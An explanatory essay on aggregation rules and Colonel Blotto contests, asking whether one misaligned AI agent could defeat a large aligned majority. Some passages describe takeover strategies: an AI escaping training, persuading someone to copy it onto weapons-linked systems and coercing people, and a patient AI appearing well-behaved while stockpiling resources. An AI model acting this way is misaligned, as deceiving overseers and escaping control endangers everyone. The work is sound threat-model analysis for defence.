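# Weakest-link and best-shot security: can one misaligned AI agent cause a catastrophe?

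## What do weakest link, total effort and best shot mean?

Weakest link, total effort and best shot are three rules for how individual efforts combine into a result that everyone shares. They come from the economics of public goods, such as flood protection or national defence, which everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they helped to pay. Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute (total effort). In 1983 the American economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that the amount often depends instead on the smallest contribution (weakest link) or the largest (best shot). He called such a rule a "social composition function"; a plainer name is "aggregation rule". In the study of defence, Sandler (2006) applied the idea to burden sharing in alliances, counter-terrorism and the spread of weapons, and showed that a different rule can lead to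 a very different policy.

The rules also help state a worry about artificial intelligence precisely. Suppose companies and individuals run a great many AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on computers and in the world rather than only answer questions. Nearly all of them behave as people want, but one is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals that its makers and users would reject. If that agent can choose where to attack and needs to succeed only once, while the others must protect every target, their greater numbers may help little. How much they help depends first on which rule applies to each side.

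### The rules and their formulas

Let n people contribute efforts x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and let X be the amount of the good that results.

| Rule | Formula | X when the efforts are 2, 5 and 9 | Whose extra unit of effort raises X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | 2 | the lowest contributor's |
| Total effort | X = x₁ + … + xₙ | 16 | anyone's |
| Best shot | X = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | 9 | the highest contributor's |

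If the person who contributes 5 doubles that to 10, the result stays at 2 under weakest link, rises from 16 to 21 under total effort, and rises from 9 to 10 under best shot. If the person who contributes 2 instead contributes nothing, the result falls from 2 to 0 under weakest link, falls from 16 to 14 under total effort, and stays at 9 under best shot.

Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest link with a circular island on which each inhabitant builds a dike along his own stretch of shore. The sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods everyone, so any extra height elsewhere is wasted. For best shot, he imagined anti-missile batteries around a city, all firing at a single incoming missile. One hit saves the city, and a second adds nothing. Treating the defence as only as good as its best battery is an idealisation, since several batteries usually do better than the best one alone. If ten batteries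 each hit with probability 0.3, independently of one another, they save the city with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. An attacker who can try many times benefits in the same way.

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the rules to computer systems, whose reliability depends on the work of many programmers and administrators. He illustrated the rules with the defence of a city. If the city has one wall and its strength depends on the builders' total effort, the rule is total effort. If the wall varies in height and the enemy can climb over at the lowest point, the rule is weakest link. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, the rule is best shot. In Varian's model, the rule yields a level of effort, F, and the probability of a successful defence, P(F), rises with F, so a low point in the wall makes defeat more likely but not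 certain. He adds that many real systems mix the rules.

Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use "weaker-link" and "better-shot" for goods that fall between the pure cases. The lowest contributions count most towards a weaker-link good and the highest count most towards a better-shot good, but the other contributions still matter. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, wrote the weaker-link side as a weighted sum of contributions in order of size. Equal weights give total effort, while a weight of one on the smallest contribution and zero on all others gives weakest link. Weights that shrink from the smallest contribution upwards give the cases in between.

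The results of the three rules differ more as the group grows. Suppose each person's effort is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. Among four people, the expected minimum is 2 and the expected maximum is 8. Among 99 people, they are 0.1 and 9.9. So a growing group does worse on average under weakest link and better under total effort and best shot. This assumes that nobody adjusts their effort to what the others do, though in practice people do.

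### What people do under each rule

Anyone who shares a public good can be tempted to free-ride, enjoying the good while leaving others to provide it. The strength of the temptation depends on the aggregation rule, and Varian worked out the consequences for security in detail. On the island, a farmer who neglects his dike floods his own fields along with everyone else's, and no neighbour can make up for him. In the city with the missile batteries, a crew that expects another crew to hit has no reason to contribute. Free riding should therefore be rarest under weakest link and most common under best shot.

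Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with laboratory games under all three rules. They wanted to explain why people free-ride far less than the traditional theory predicts. One possible reason is that the amount of many public goods is not the sum of people's contributions. In their best-shot game, one player chooses a contribution, the second sees it and then chooses their own, and both receive the good at the level of the larger contribution. A selfish first player gives nothing, because the second must then either pay for the good alone or go without. When players moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules, with the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. Neugebauer, Poulsen and Schram (2008), in *Fairness and reciprocity in the Hawk–Dove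 Game*, judged from the earlier best-shot evidence that the theoretical prediction was very accurate.

A later experiment shows how much of this behaviour comes from the rule itself. In *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002) recruited 126 people from economics courses at the University of Wisconsin and had them play 14 rounds in pairs, with anonymous, changing partners. Players bought "investment units" at ten cents each, and both members of a pair earned a return based on their purchases. One group played total effort with simultaneous choices, another played total effort in turn, and the third played best shot in turn. The payoff table was the same for all three groups, but best shot used the larger of the two purchases instead of their sum.

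When players move in turn, theory predicts that in both games the first player buys nothing and earns $1.14, while the second buys eight units and earns $0.35. Over the last five rounds, 61 per cent of best-shot pairs reached this outcome, compared with only 17 per cent of total-effort pairs. Theory also predicts that one player will pay the whole cost when both choose simultaneously, but only 1 per cent of pairs reached that outcome.

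Andreoni and colleagues attribute the gap to fairness. Under total effort both players' contributions count, so they could split the burden evenly, which would leave the exploited player better off. Under best shot the smaller purchase is wasted, so efficiency requires one player to buy nothing. The players were pairs of students who earned about $13 each. The experiment had no weakest-link game, so it supports only the best-shot half of Hirshleifer's prediction. The weakest-link half is also less secure than the 1989 result suggests. When everyone matches everyone else's effort, the outcome is stable at a low level of effort as well as at a high one. Hirshleifer expected groups to settle on the highest stable level, but Cornes and Hartley note that experiments have not supported this.

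### Two sides, two rules

Unlike the sea, an attacker searches for the lowest stretch of a dike. An attacker's own efforts also combine by some rule. Applying this to AI requires a few terms. An *agent ecosystem* is a collection of many AI agents, run by different people and organisations, that act in a shared environment. A *deviant agent* is an agent in the ecosystem that pursues harmful goals, which the aligned majority would oppose. The *deviant share* is the fraction of the ecosystem's total resources that deviant agents hold. If one of a thousand equally well-equipped agents is deviant, the share is 0.1 per cent. A *front* is a separate target or route of attack that needs its own defence, such as a power grid's control network or a laboratory that makes DNA to order. A *catastrophe* is harm so large that society cannot recover from it and try again.

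If a breach on any front brings catastrophe, the defense is only as strong as its worst-defended front. The attacker does as well as its best attempt, because its failures matter little once one attempt has worked. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models this pairing. In one of its examples, a system of programs is only as safe as the program that lets a virus in, while only one of the virus writers needs to get through.

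In their model two groups fight over a prize, and each member decides separately how much effort to spend. Let A be the highest effort among the attackers and D the lowest among the defenders. The attackers win with probability A/(A + D). If each attacker values victory at v and each defender values it at w, there is one stable outcome in which no set of allies could gain by changing course together:

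- one attacker spends v²w/(v + w)², and all the other attackers spend nothing;
- every defender spends vw²/(v + w)².

If both values are 100, the single active attacker and each defender spend 25, and each side wins half the time, so ten defenders spend 250 in total to the attacker's 25. No defender can spend less and rely on the others, because any cut lowers D for the whole group. Adding attackers changes nothing, because under the best-shot rule the extra ones have no reason to act. In this model, one deviant agent is therefore no weaker than many, although the model leaves out what many agents gain from making independent attempts.

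The heavy burden on the defenders depends on the assumption that each of them holds a link nobody else can cover, and that a failure at that link loses everything. An agent ecosystem need not be arranged that way. If a thousand aligned agents guard ten fronts, a hundred to each, and the efforts on any one front add up, the defence of the whole is min(S₁, …, S₁₀), where Sᵢ is the sum of efforts on front i. The rule is total effort within a front and weakest link across fronts. One idle agent takes a hundredth off the defence of one front, and idleness is fatal only where that agent was the sole guard. The majority is at a disadvantage because of the number of fronts it has to hold, and weak members matter much less.

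### Why the label belongs to the situation

Chowdhury and Topolyan's examples suggest that whether a technology is weakest-link depends on the task, because the same parties change places when their task changes. When intelligence agencies hunt a terrorist organisation, the agencies have the best-shot rule and the terrorists have the weakest-link rule, because one agency that uncovers one plot can expose the whole network. When the terrorists attack, the positions reverse, because any successful attack serves the terrorists' purpose and is a loss for the agencies. Firms in a secret price-fixing cartel are in the same position as the hunted terrorists, because if one firm hides its part badly, the competition authority of any one country can bring down the whole cartel. A deviant agent that must hide its preparations from many independent monitors would be in much the same position as the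 cartel, however well placed it would be once it was ready to strike.

Layout matters as much as roles do. The same three locks can follow any of the three rules, depending on how the doors are arranged and whether the burglar is limited by time or by skill. Suppose the locks take him 2, 5 and 9 minutes to open. If they are on three street doors that all open into the same hall, he chooses the easiest and is inside after 2 minutes, so the rule is weakest link. If they are on three doors along a single corridor, an arrangement engineers call redundancy, he has to get through all of them. That takes 16 minutes, and the rule is total effort. Now suppose he has unlimited time but can open only locks up to a certain grade, which he opens at once. In the corridor, only the best lock then matters, so the rule is best shot.

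The street doors are a weakest-link case only because they open into a shared hall. If each door led to a separate flat, a burglar who forced the 2-minute lock would get one tenant's belongings and would need another 5 minutes to reach the next tenant's. Losses would add up one flat at a time, and the tenants could change the locks after the first break-in. The weakest-link rule governs the whole building only if a single break-in makes every tenant lose everything.

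## Why might a single successful attack be enough?

The fear that one deviant agent could bring about a catastrophe assumes a world like the building with the shared hall, where one forced door costs every tenant everything. It also assumes a good deal about the burglar. At its strongest, the argument has five premises:

1. One success is catastrophic and irreversible, so the defenders never get the chance to learn from it.
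2. The attacker chooses the front, and can therefore strike where the defence is weakest.
3. The attacker can repeat its attempts, because a failure neither disarms it nor exposes it.
4. Every front needs its own defence, so effort spent on one does nothing for the rest.
5. The attacker has enough ability to succeed somewhere, meaning that on at least one front its chance of success stays above some fixed level, however small.

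If all five hold, catastrophe becomes practically certain given enough time, and a larger aligned majority can only delay it. Let pᵢ be the chance that one attempt on front i succeeds. The attacker chooses which of the m fronts to attack, so each attempt can succeed with probability p = max(p₁, …, pₘ). To survive k independent attempts, the defenders must stop every one, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ. This probability shrinks towards zero as k grows, so long as p does not shrink too.

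The conclusion requires all three of irreversibility, repetition and ability. The attacker's choice of front and the need for separate defences only affect how soon an attack succeeds. An attacker that struck at random would also succeed eventually, and defenders whose effort covered every front at once could lower every pᵢ, but not to zero. A separate calculation is needed to find how many times the attacker's resources the defenders need to offset its choice of target.

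### The Brighton bomb

The best-known version of the argument comes from the Irish Republican Army (IRA), the paramilitary group that fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland. On 12 October 1984, it bombed the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, and her cabinet were staying for their party conference. The bomb killed five people and damaged Thatcher's rooms, but she survived. In a statement claiming the attack, which Mac Eoin reproduces in *IRA bombs British Cabinet in Brighton*, the IRA told the British that "we only have to be lucky once- you will have to be lucky always".

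The reasoning was sound for Thatcher herself, since death is irreversible, but much weaker for the British state. McIntyre (2024) points out that she would have been only the second British prime minister to be assassinated, after Spencer Perceval in 1812, and the state had outlived Perceval. The conference resumed barely six hours after the blast. The IRA's attempts also took planning and put its members at risk. According to the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*, the bomber hid the device in room 629 with a long time-fuse, 24 days before it exploded. The police still caught him, and he went to prison.

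### Easy nukes and the vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a world where the premise about irreversible harm might hold for everyone. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or shades of grey (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

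Bostrom's main example, "easy nukes", imagines a different history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

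Szilard could hardly have kept the secret, because persuading colleagues to stay silent would have meant telling them why. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the banned physicists would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery themselves. A ban on glass would probably have come only after several cities were destroyed, and pieces of glass would still have been everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities, live without electricity or glass, and face harsh punishment, perhaps immediate execution, for keeping the forbidden materials.

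Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines that condition by three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. There is no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, so that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual". He finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people in a population of eight billion.

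Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He deliberately sets this bar lower than irrecoverable catastrophe because he wants to know when the danger would justify drastic countermeasures, and he thinks a catastrophe short of extinction would justify them.

Easy nukes do not satisfy the first premise, because one bomb destroys one city, and a single person would struggle to build hundreds of bombs and carry them to hundreds of cities. Civilisation falls in this scenario because hundreds of people each destroy a city, so the outcome depends more on the attackers' total effort than on their best shot. In Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes" scenario, five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, and civilisation might well cope. In his "moderately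 easy bio-doom" scenario, a group of the same size and skill also needs a year, but produces a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release. One success by one group is then enough, and Bostrom expects civilisation to last only a few years. The argument about a single deviant agent requires something like moderately easy bio-doom.

Bostrom also argues that reducing the number of attackers may achieve little. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from such technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance how many attackers it would take to cause a catastrophe with a new technology, and the number could be one or many thousands. Halving the residual prevents the catastrophe only if that number lies between the residual's old size and its new one. If the number is equally likely to fall anywhere across four powers of ten on a logarithmic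 scale, halving the residual makes a difference in at most 0.3/4 of cases, or about 7.5 per cent, because a factor of two covers about 0.3 of one power of ten. Bostrom makes an exception for the early years of a technology, when only a few specialists can use it and screening them could help considerably.

Bostrom's general remedy is to leave the semi-anarchic condition through much stronger global governance and through policing that stops attacks before they happen. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI systems checking the recordings for suspicious activity. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He does not claim that such surveillance is right all things considered. He calls the hypothesis an open question, although he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

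### Objections and replies

The essay *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* questions whether the attackers are as dangerous as Bostrom supposes. Groups that threaten mass destruction to get something may accept a bargain. Groups that want destruction for its own sake are fewer, and probably less competent and less well connected. It also argues that very bad events that look feasible keep not happening. Either they are harder to cause than they seem, or the people who want them are not very capable, or existing prevention works better than we think.

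Some groups that wanted to cause mass destruction have had money and organisation. Bostrom's examples include the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons. Incompetence is also a weaker safeguard against AI agents than against people. A cult devoted to ending the world has trouble recruiting good scientists, but an AI agent whose goals go wrong may keep all the skills of the model it runs on.

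The absence of a catastrophe so far is much better evidence against high risks than against low ones. If the chance of nuclear war had been 7 per cent every year from the Soviet Union's first bomb test in 1949 until 2019, the chance of getting through those 70 years without one would have been under 1 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it would have been about 49 per cent, so 70 years without nuclear war are weak evidence about whether the risk is that high. They are even weaker evidence about the risk from technologies that nobody had during those years.

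Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives another reason to distrust the record. He argues that an easy way to wreck the planet could exist even though nobody has hit on it by accident, because accidents explore only a tiny part of what is possible, while someone who understands the science can search in the right place. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire would be almost unknown there, but inhabitants who learned enough chemistry could use a little oxygen and a strong spark to start a blaze that fed on the sand and the air and spread across the planet. Nielsen does not claim that such a recipe exists on Earth. He treats the choice between the vulnerable world hypothesis and a rival "friendly world hypothesis", on which technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end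 of civilisation near-inevitable, as open.

*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that good vaccines or protective equipment could answer an engineered pandemic without any surveillance, and that the outcome depends on relative cost. If a virus costs its makers $5 per infection, a vaccine at $1 a dose or a mask at 50 cents might be enough. One critic replies that if masks would save us, the virus was never a black ball in Bostrom's sense. This is true by definition, but it leaves open whether any real technology is a black ball. A stronger reply is that a dangerous technology may need to be used only once, in one place, while the protection may have to work everywhere and all the time, so the attack can come first even if both technologies arrive together. The same critic concedes that far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one. Which consideration matters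 more depends on the kind of harm.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats the apocalyptic residual as a fixed group. People join it because of what happens to them, and Ćirković thinks totalitarian rule is one of the main causes, so intrusive surveillance could create more of the attackers it is supposed to catch. He would rather map possible technologies in advance and steer research away from the dangerous ones. He also suspects that even the easiest forms of mass destruction would take some minimum number of people working together. If he is right, a lone attacker would not satisfy the premise about ability, and neither would a lone AI agent unless it could do the work of several people or recruit help.

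Bostrom's remedy, worldwide surveillance, is also vulnerable to a single successful attack. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* warns that such a system would be a single point of failure, and that people with bad intentions would try to get jobs inside it. Anyone who captured it once could do irreversible harm. Bostrom makes a similar concession about a world government.

### One domain may be enough

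For AI, the argument concerns domains such as hacking, biology or persuasion, each of which may contain many fronts. Suppose aligned AI systems guard computer networks, watch for new pathogens and protect power stations, and succeed almost everywhere. If a misaligned AI can win in one domain, and winning there is enough to take control, the aligned systems' success in the other domains will not prevent a takeover. In one hypothetical sequence, an AI escapes its training environment and persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to weapons of mass destruction. It then fires one weapon and threatens to fire more unless people obey.

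Winning in a "sufficient" domain defeats the whole defence by definition, so the argument depends almost entirely on showing that some single domain is sufficient. A pathogen that kills most people plausibly qualifies. Skill at persuasion, however great, seems to need something else to act on. The hypothetical sequence draws on hacking, persuasion and military systems, and defenders have a chance to interrupt it at each step. It therefore illustrates an attack that needs several successes in a row, and would support the premise about ability only if the defenders were weak at every step.

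A misaligned AI can also use methods that defensive AI systems can't. People and companies are responsible for what their defensive systems do, so those systems have to stay within the law. They may have no right to enter a stranger's computer, even to stop an ongoing attack, whereas a misaligned AI can break into servers, steal money and use it to hire people. However, defenders can openly use money, staff, public trust and the police, which the attacker must do without or obtain by deceit. An AI that faithfully serves an owner determined to seize power would pose the same problem. It counts as a deviant agent because the aligned majority would oppose its goals.

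Timing affects whether the premise about repetition holds. A patient AI might spend years making itself useful, gather access and resources, and then make one well-prepared attempt. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months might attack early, despite poor odds, because it would lose the chance by waiting. Any single hasty attempt is less dangerous than a well-prepared one. If several hasty systems try and fail, they also give defenders warnings that a patient AI would not.

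### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.001, one chance in a thousand, it grows like this:

| Attempts (k) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

A thousand attempts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, produce one success on average. Success is still not certain, because some sets of a thousand attempts contain two or three successes and others contain none.

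If each of k independent attempts has a small probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. This is close to 1 − e^(−pk), so the risk depends almost entirely on the product pk. Defenders who make each attempt ten times less likely to succeed can withstand ten times as many attempts at the same overall risk, but an attacker that learns to make attempts ten times faster cancels the improvement. The IRA had to hide a bomb for weeks to make one attempt on Thatcher, while software can try thousands of passwords in an afternoon.

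The formula also shows how much an attacker gains by choosing the weakest front. Suppose that p is 0.0001 on nine fronts and 0.001 on a tenth. Over 1,000 attempts, an attacker that always targets the tenth has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with 17 per cent for an attacker that picks a front at random each time.

Bostrom's point about halving the number of attackers applies to technologies so easy to use that nearly everyone who tries succeeds. Where attempts usually fail, the benefit of halving the number of attackers depends on how many attempts there were. If each attempt independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, cutting attempts from 100 to 50 lowers the risk of at least one success from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent, but cutting them from 5,000 to 2,500 lowers it only from 99.3 to 91.8 per cent. Making misaligned agents rarer is therefore well worth doing while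 attempts are few and difficult, but helps much less once they are numerous.

All these figures assume that attempts are independent, but often they are not, because the same obstacle can defeat every attempt. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a front is impossible to breach, and that otherwise each attempt on it succeeds with probability 0.002. The average chance per attempt is still 0.001, but 1,000 attempts now give a 43 per cent chance of at least one success instead of 63 per cent, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50 per cent.

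### When the chance falls fast enough

Repetition makes catastrophe inevitable only if the chance of catastrophe per attempt, or per year, does not fall fast enough. If that chance is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in every period after that, the chance of surviving for ever is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × …, or about 81 per cent. If it stayed at 10 per cent, the chance of survival would fall to 35 per cent after ten periods and to half a per cent after fifty.

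Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, worked out the general case. If the yearly chance of war falls by a constant proportion, the probability that war ever comes stays below 1, whatever the chance was at the start. If the chance does not fall, or if the proportion by which it falls itself shrinks at a constant rate, war becomes certain in the end. They also found that the speed of the fall is especially important compared with the starting point. The chance of surviving for ever illustrates this:

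| Chance in the first period | No fall | Falls by a tenth each period | Halves each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 36% | 81% |
| 5% | 0% | 60% | 90% |

When the risk falls slowly, starting at 5 per cent per period instead of 10 raises the chance of survival from 36 to 60 per cent. The chance of survival rises to 81 per cent if the risk starts at 10 per cent but halves every period.

The chance that an attack eventually succeeds falls when defenders learn more from a failed attack than the attacker does. A failure can reveal the method, the weak point and sometimes the attacker, who may then be unable to try again, as happened with the Brighton bomber. Smaller disasters can also create the political will for better defences. Bostrom expects that the public would accept very harsh measures after the loss of a few cities. He adds that this political will may never form if there is no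 clear warning of the danger, and that the time between discovery and attack could be as short as hours or days. New protective technology can close a vulnerability altogether. Sometimes a change in circumstances is enough. Nielsen notes that whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems already deal with it.

Other changes raise the chance. Attackers also study their failures. Bostrom expects that a dangerous technology might at first need special equipment and expertise, then come within reach of an average person some years later. Similarly, more capable AI models would give a deviant agent skills that its predecessors lacked. One spectacular attack can also give the idea to people who would never have thought of it.

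A defence that appears to work can also do harm by tempting people to neglect other defences. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* makes this point about surveillance. The chance of a successful attack in each period may then stop falling at some low level, and if it stays fixed above zero, an attack will eventually succeed. At 0.1 per cent per period, the chance of lasting another thousand periods is 37 per cent.

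## How large a majority offsets the attacker's choice of target?

An attacker that chooses its target forces the defenders to guard every front. Game theory can quantify that burden using Colonel Blotto games, in which two sides divide limited forces among several battlefields without seeing each other's plans. The French mathematician Émile Borel described the first such game in 1921, but there was no general method for unequal sides and more than two battlefields until 2006. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) surveys the results since then, including one for a defender who must hold every battlefield against an attacker who needs to win only one.

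### The contest

This section models the aligned majority as one defender with X units of resources, and the deviant agent as an attacker with Y units. The units could be computing power, money or skilled working time, but must be the same for both sides. The model includes only the n fronts where a single loss would be catastrophic. Each side secretly divides its resources among these fronts. The side that commits more to a front wins it, and the defender wins ties. The defence succeeds only if it holds all n fronts.

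Budgets have to hold only on average, so a side may exceed its budget on one occasion if it spends less on others. Theorists adopted this assumption because it makes the game much easier to solve, but it also affects what the results mean.

Both sides have to be unpredictable. Suppose there are 10 fronts, the defender has 100 units and the attacker has 10. If the defender always puts 10 units on each front, the attacker can put slightly more than 10 on any one of them and win almost every time. If the attacker always strikes the same front, the defender can move everything there. If the attacker picks a front at random but always uses 10 units, the defender can put 10 on every front and never lose.

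In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its plan alone, the defender draws a random number between 0 and 20 and puts that amount on every front. The attacker picks one front at random and puts a random amount between 0 and 20 on it. Each side is equally likely to have the larger amount, so the defence holds half the time. Splitting the attack would not help, because every front has the same level of defence. An attack of 10 units on one front succeeds when the defender's number is below 10, which is half the time. Two attacks of 5 units succeed only when the number is below 5, which is a quarter of the time.

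The general result, which Paarporn and Marden adapt from earlier work, has two cases:

- if X is at least nY, the defence holds with probability 1 − nY/(2X);
- if X is less than nY, it holds with probability X/(2nY).

In the better-resourced case, the defender draws its strength on each front evenly from 0 to 2X/n, which averages X/n per front and X in total. An attack of strength y on one front then succeeds with probability ny/(2X), for any y up to 2X/n. Because this probability is proportional to y, an attacker whose total strength averages Y cannot succeed with probability above nY/(2X), however it distributes that strength. The attacker does nothing with probability 1 − nY/X, and otherwise strikes one random front with a strength drawn evenly from 0 to 2X/n. Against that plan, an extra unit of defence is worth the same on every front, so the defender gains nothing by rearranging its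 forces.

When X is below nY, the attacker strikes every time, with a strength between 0 and 2Y. The defender does not have enough resources to match this on every front every time, so it matches the attacker on all fronts with probability X/(nY) and otherwise leaves them all undefended. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, 2026) gives these strategies explicitly. Defending only some fronts would waste resources, because an attacker that spreads small forces across all of them would get through at any empty one.

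Paarporn and Marden point out that in a weakest-link contest with n fronts, the defender does exactly as well as it would against an attacker with n times the budget in an ordinary Blotto contest, where the values of the fronts add up. In the ordinary contest, a defender with 1,000 times the attacker's resources keeps 99.95 per cent of the total value on average, whether there are ten fronts or ten thousand. The number of fronts therefore matters in the weakest-link contest only because losing one front means losing everything.

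### A thousand to one

Suppose 1,000 aligned agents face one deviant agent, and all the agents have equal resources, so X = 1,000 and Y = 1.

| Fronts (n) | Chance of a breach | How often the attacker strikes | Largest force it uses | How often the defender defends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 1% of the time | 200 | always |
| 100 | 5% | 10% of the time | 20 | always |
| 1,000 | 50% | always | 2 | always |
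| 10,000 | 95% | always | 2 | 10% of the time |

At 1,000 fronts, the attacker and defender have even odds. Up to that point, increasing the number of fronts tenfold also increases the risk tenfold, while beyond it the same increase cuts the defender's chance of holding to a tenth. A thousand-to-one majority can therefore leave the defender very likely to hold or very likely to fail, depending on the number of fronts, which is unrelated to how many agents are aligned.

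The attacker's behaviour in the top two rows may be unrealistic. With ten fronts, the defender has an average of 100 units on each, enough to completely stop an attacker that could never spend more than 1 unit. The half per cent risk comes from an attacker that does nothing 99 times in 100 and strikes with up to 200 units the other time. If budgets were strict limits, a defender with X of at least nY could put Y or more on every front and never lose, so the risk in the first three rows would be zero.

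So below the even point, the danger in this model comes entirely from the attacker's ability to save up resources. Whether a real attacker can do this depends on the resource. Stolen money can be saved, as can software flaws until somebody else finds them, but unused computing time cannot. The defender can also vary its spending from one occasion to the next, but it gains less from this because it does not know when the attack will come. An attacker that saves up is also inactive most of the time, and during that time it may look like any well-behaved agent.

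### The tolerable deviant share

In this contest the deviant share is Y/(X + Y). The defence has an even chance of holding when X = nY, which makes the deviant share 1/(n + 1). For a 95 per cent chance of holding, the chance of failure, nY/(2X), must equal 0.05, so X must be 10nY and the deviant share can be no more than 1/(10n + 1). For 99 per cent, X must be 50nY and the limit falls to 1/(50n + 1).

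| Fronts (n) | Share for an even chance | Share for a 95% defence | Share for a 99% defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9.1% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.99% | 0.20% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.10% | 0.020% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.010% | 0.0020% |

These are shares of resources, so counting agents can mislead. A single deviant agent with a hundred times an ordinary agent's computing power uses up as much of the allowance as a hundred ordinary deviant agents that pool their efforts.

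Adding aligned agents lowers the risk of a breach only if the number of fronts grows more slowly. Suppose 1,000 aligned agents guard 100 fronts against one deviant agent, and the risk is 5 per cent. If the majority grows to 10,000 and the fronts stay at 100, the risk falls to 0.5 per cent. If the fronts also grow to 1,000, because every new agent brings new systems to protect, the risk stays at 5 per cent. If the number of deviant agents also grows tenfold, to 10, and they combine their resources, the risk rises to 50 per cent.

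Better defensive technology works in the opposite direction. The *defensive advantage*, a, is the factor by which a unit of defence outweighs a unit of attack on the same front. The defender then fights as if it had aX units, and the share at which the chances are even becomes a/(n + a). With 100 fronts, a defensive advantage of 10 raises that share from about 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, the same as with only 10 fronts and no defensive advantage. A large enough number of fronts can cancel any fixed advantage.

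### When luck decides each front

In the contest so far, even a slightly larger force is certain to win. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) studies the same all-or-nothing contest under the softer rule that Chowdhury and Topolyan later used for their two groups. Here the rule applies to each front separately, so the defender holds a front with probability D/(A + D), where A and D are the amounts the attacker and defender place there. Neither side has a fixed budget. The attacker again values success at v and the defender at w, and the total amount each side places is subtracted from its payoff.

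*The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) restates the equilibrium and proves that it is the only one. If w is at least (n − 1)v, both sides spend on every front, and the defender holds each one with probability w/(v + w) and all of them with probability (w/(v + w))ⁿ. If w is less than (n − 1)v, the defender fights with probability w/((n − 1)v) and otherwise spends nothing. When it fights, it outspends the attacker by n − 1 to 1 on every front, but if n is large it still holds all of them only a little over a third of the time.

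Take a defender that values success 100 times as highly as the attacker does, with w = 100 and v = 1:

| Fronts (n) | Chance that the defence holds | Defender's average gain after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 82 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.7% | 0 |

At 1,000 fronts, the defender fights only one time in ten. It does equally well by fighting or surrendering, because a full defence uses up everything it could expect to win. Its expected payoff is therefore zero, although it can still win when it fights.

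Clark and Konrad also found that even if the defender has a large advantage on every front, its payoff is still zero when there are enough fronts. If the advantage multiplies each unit of defence by a, the defender holds a front with probability aD/(A + aD) and makes a gain only while n is less than 1 + aw/v. In the example, an advantage of 10 moves the break-even point from 101 fronts to 1,001.

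Surrender makes sense for an army or a company that can weigh a loss against the money needed to prevent it. It makes much less sense when the loss would be irrecoverable for everyone, because there would be little left to save the money for. Such a defender would spend all it had, and the question would again be whether that was enough.

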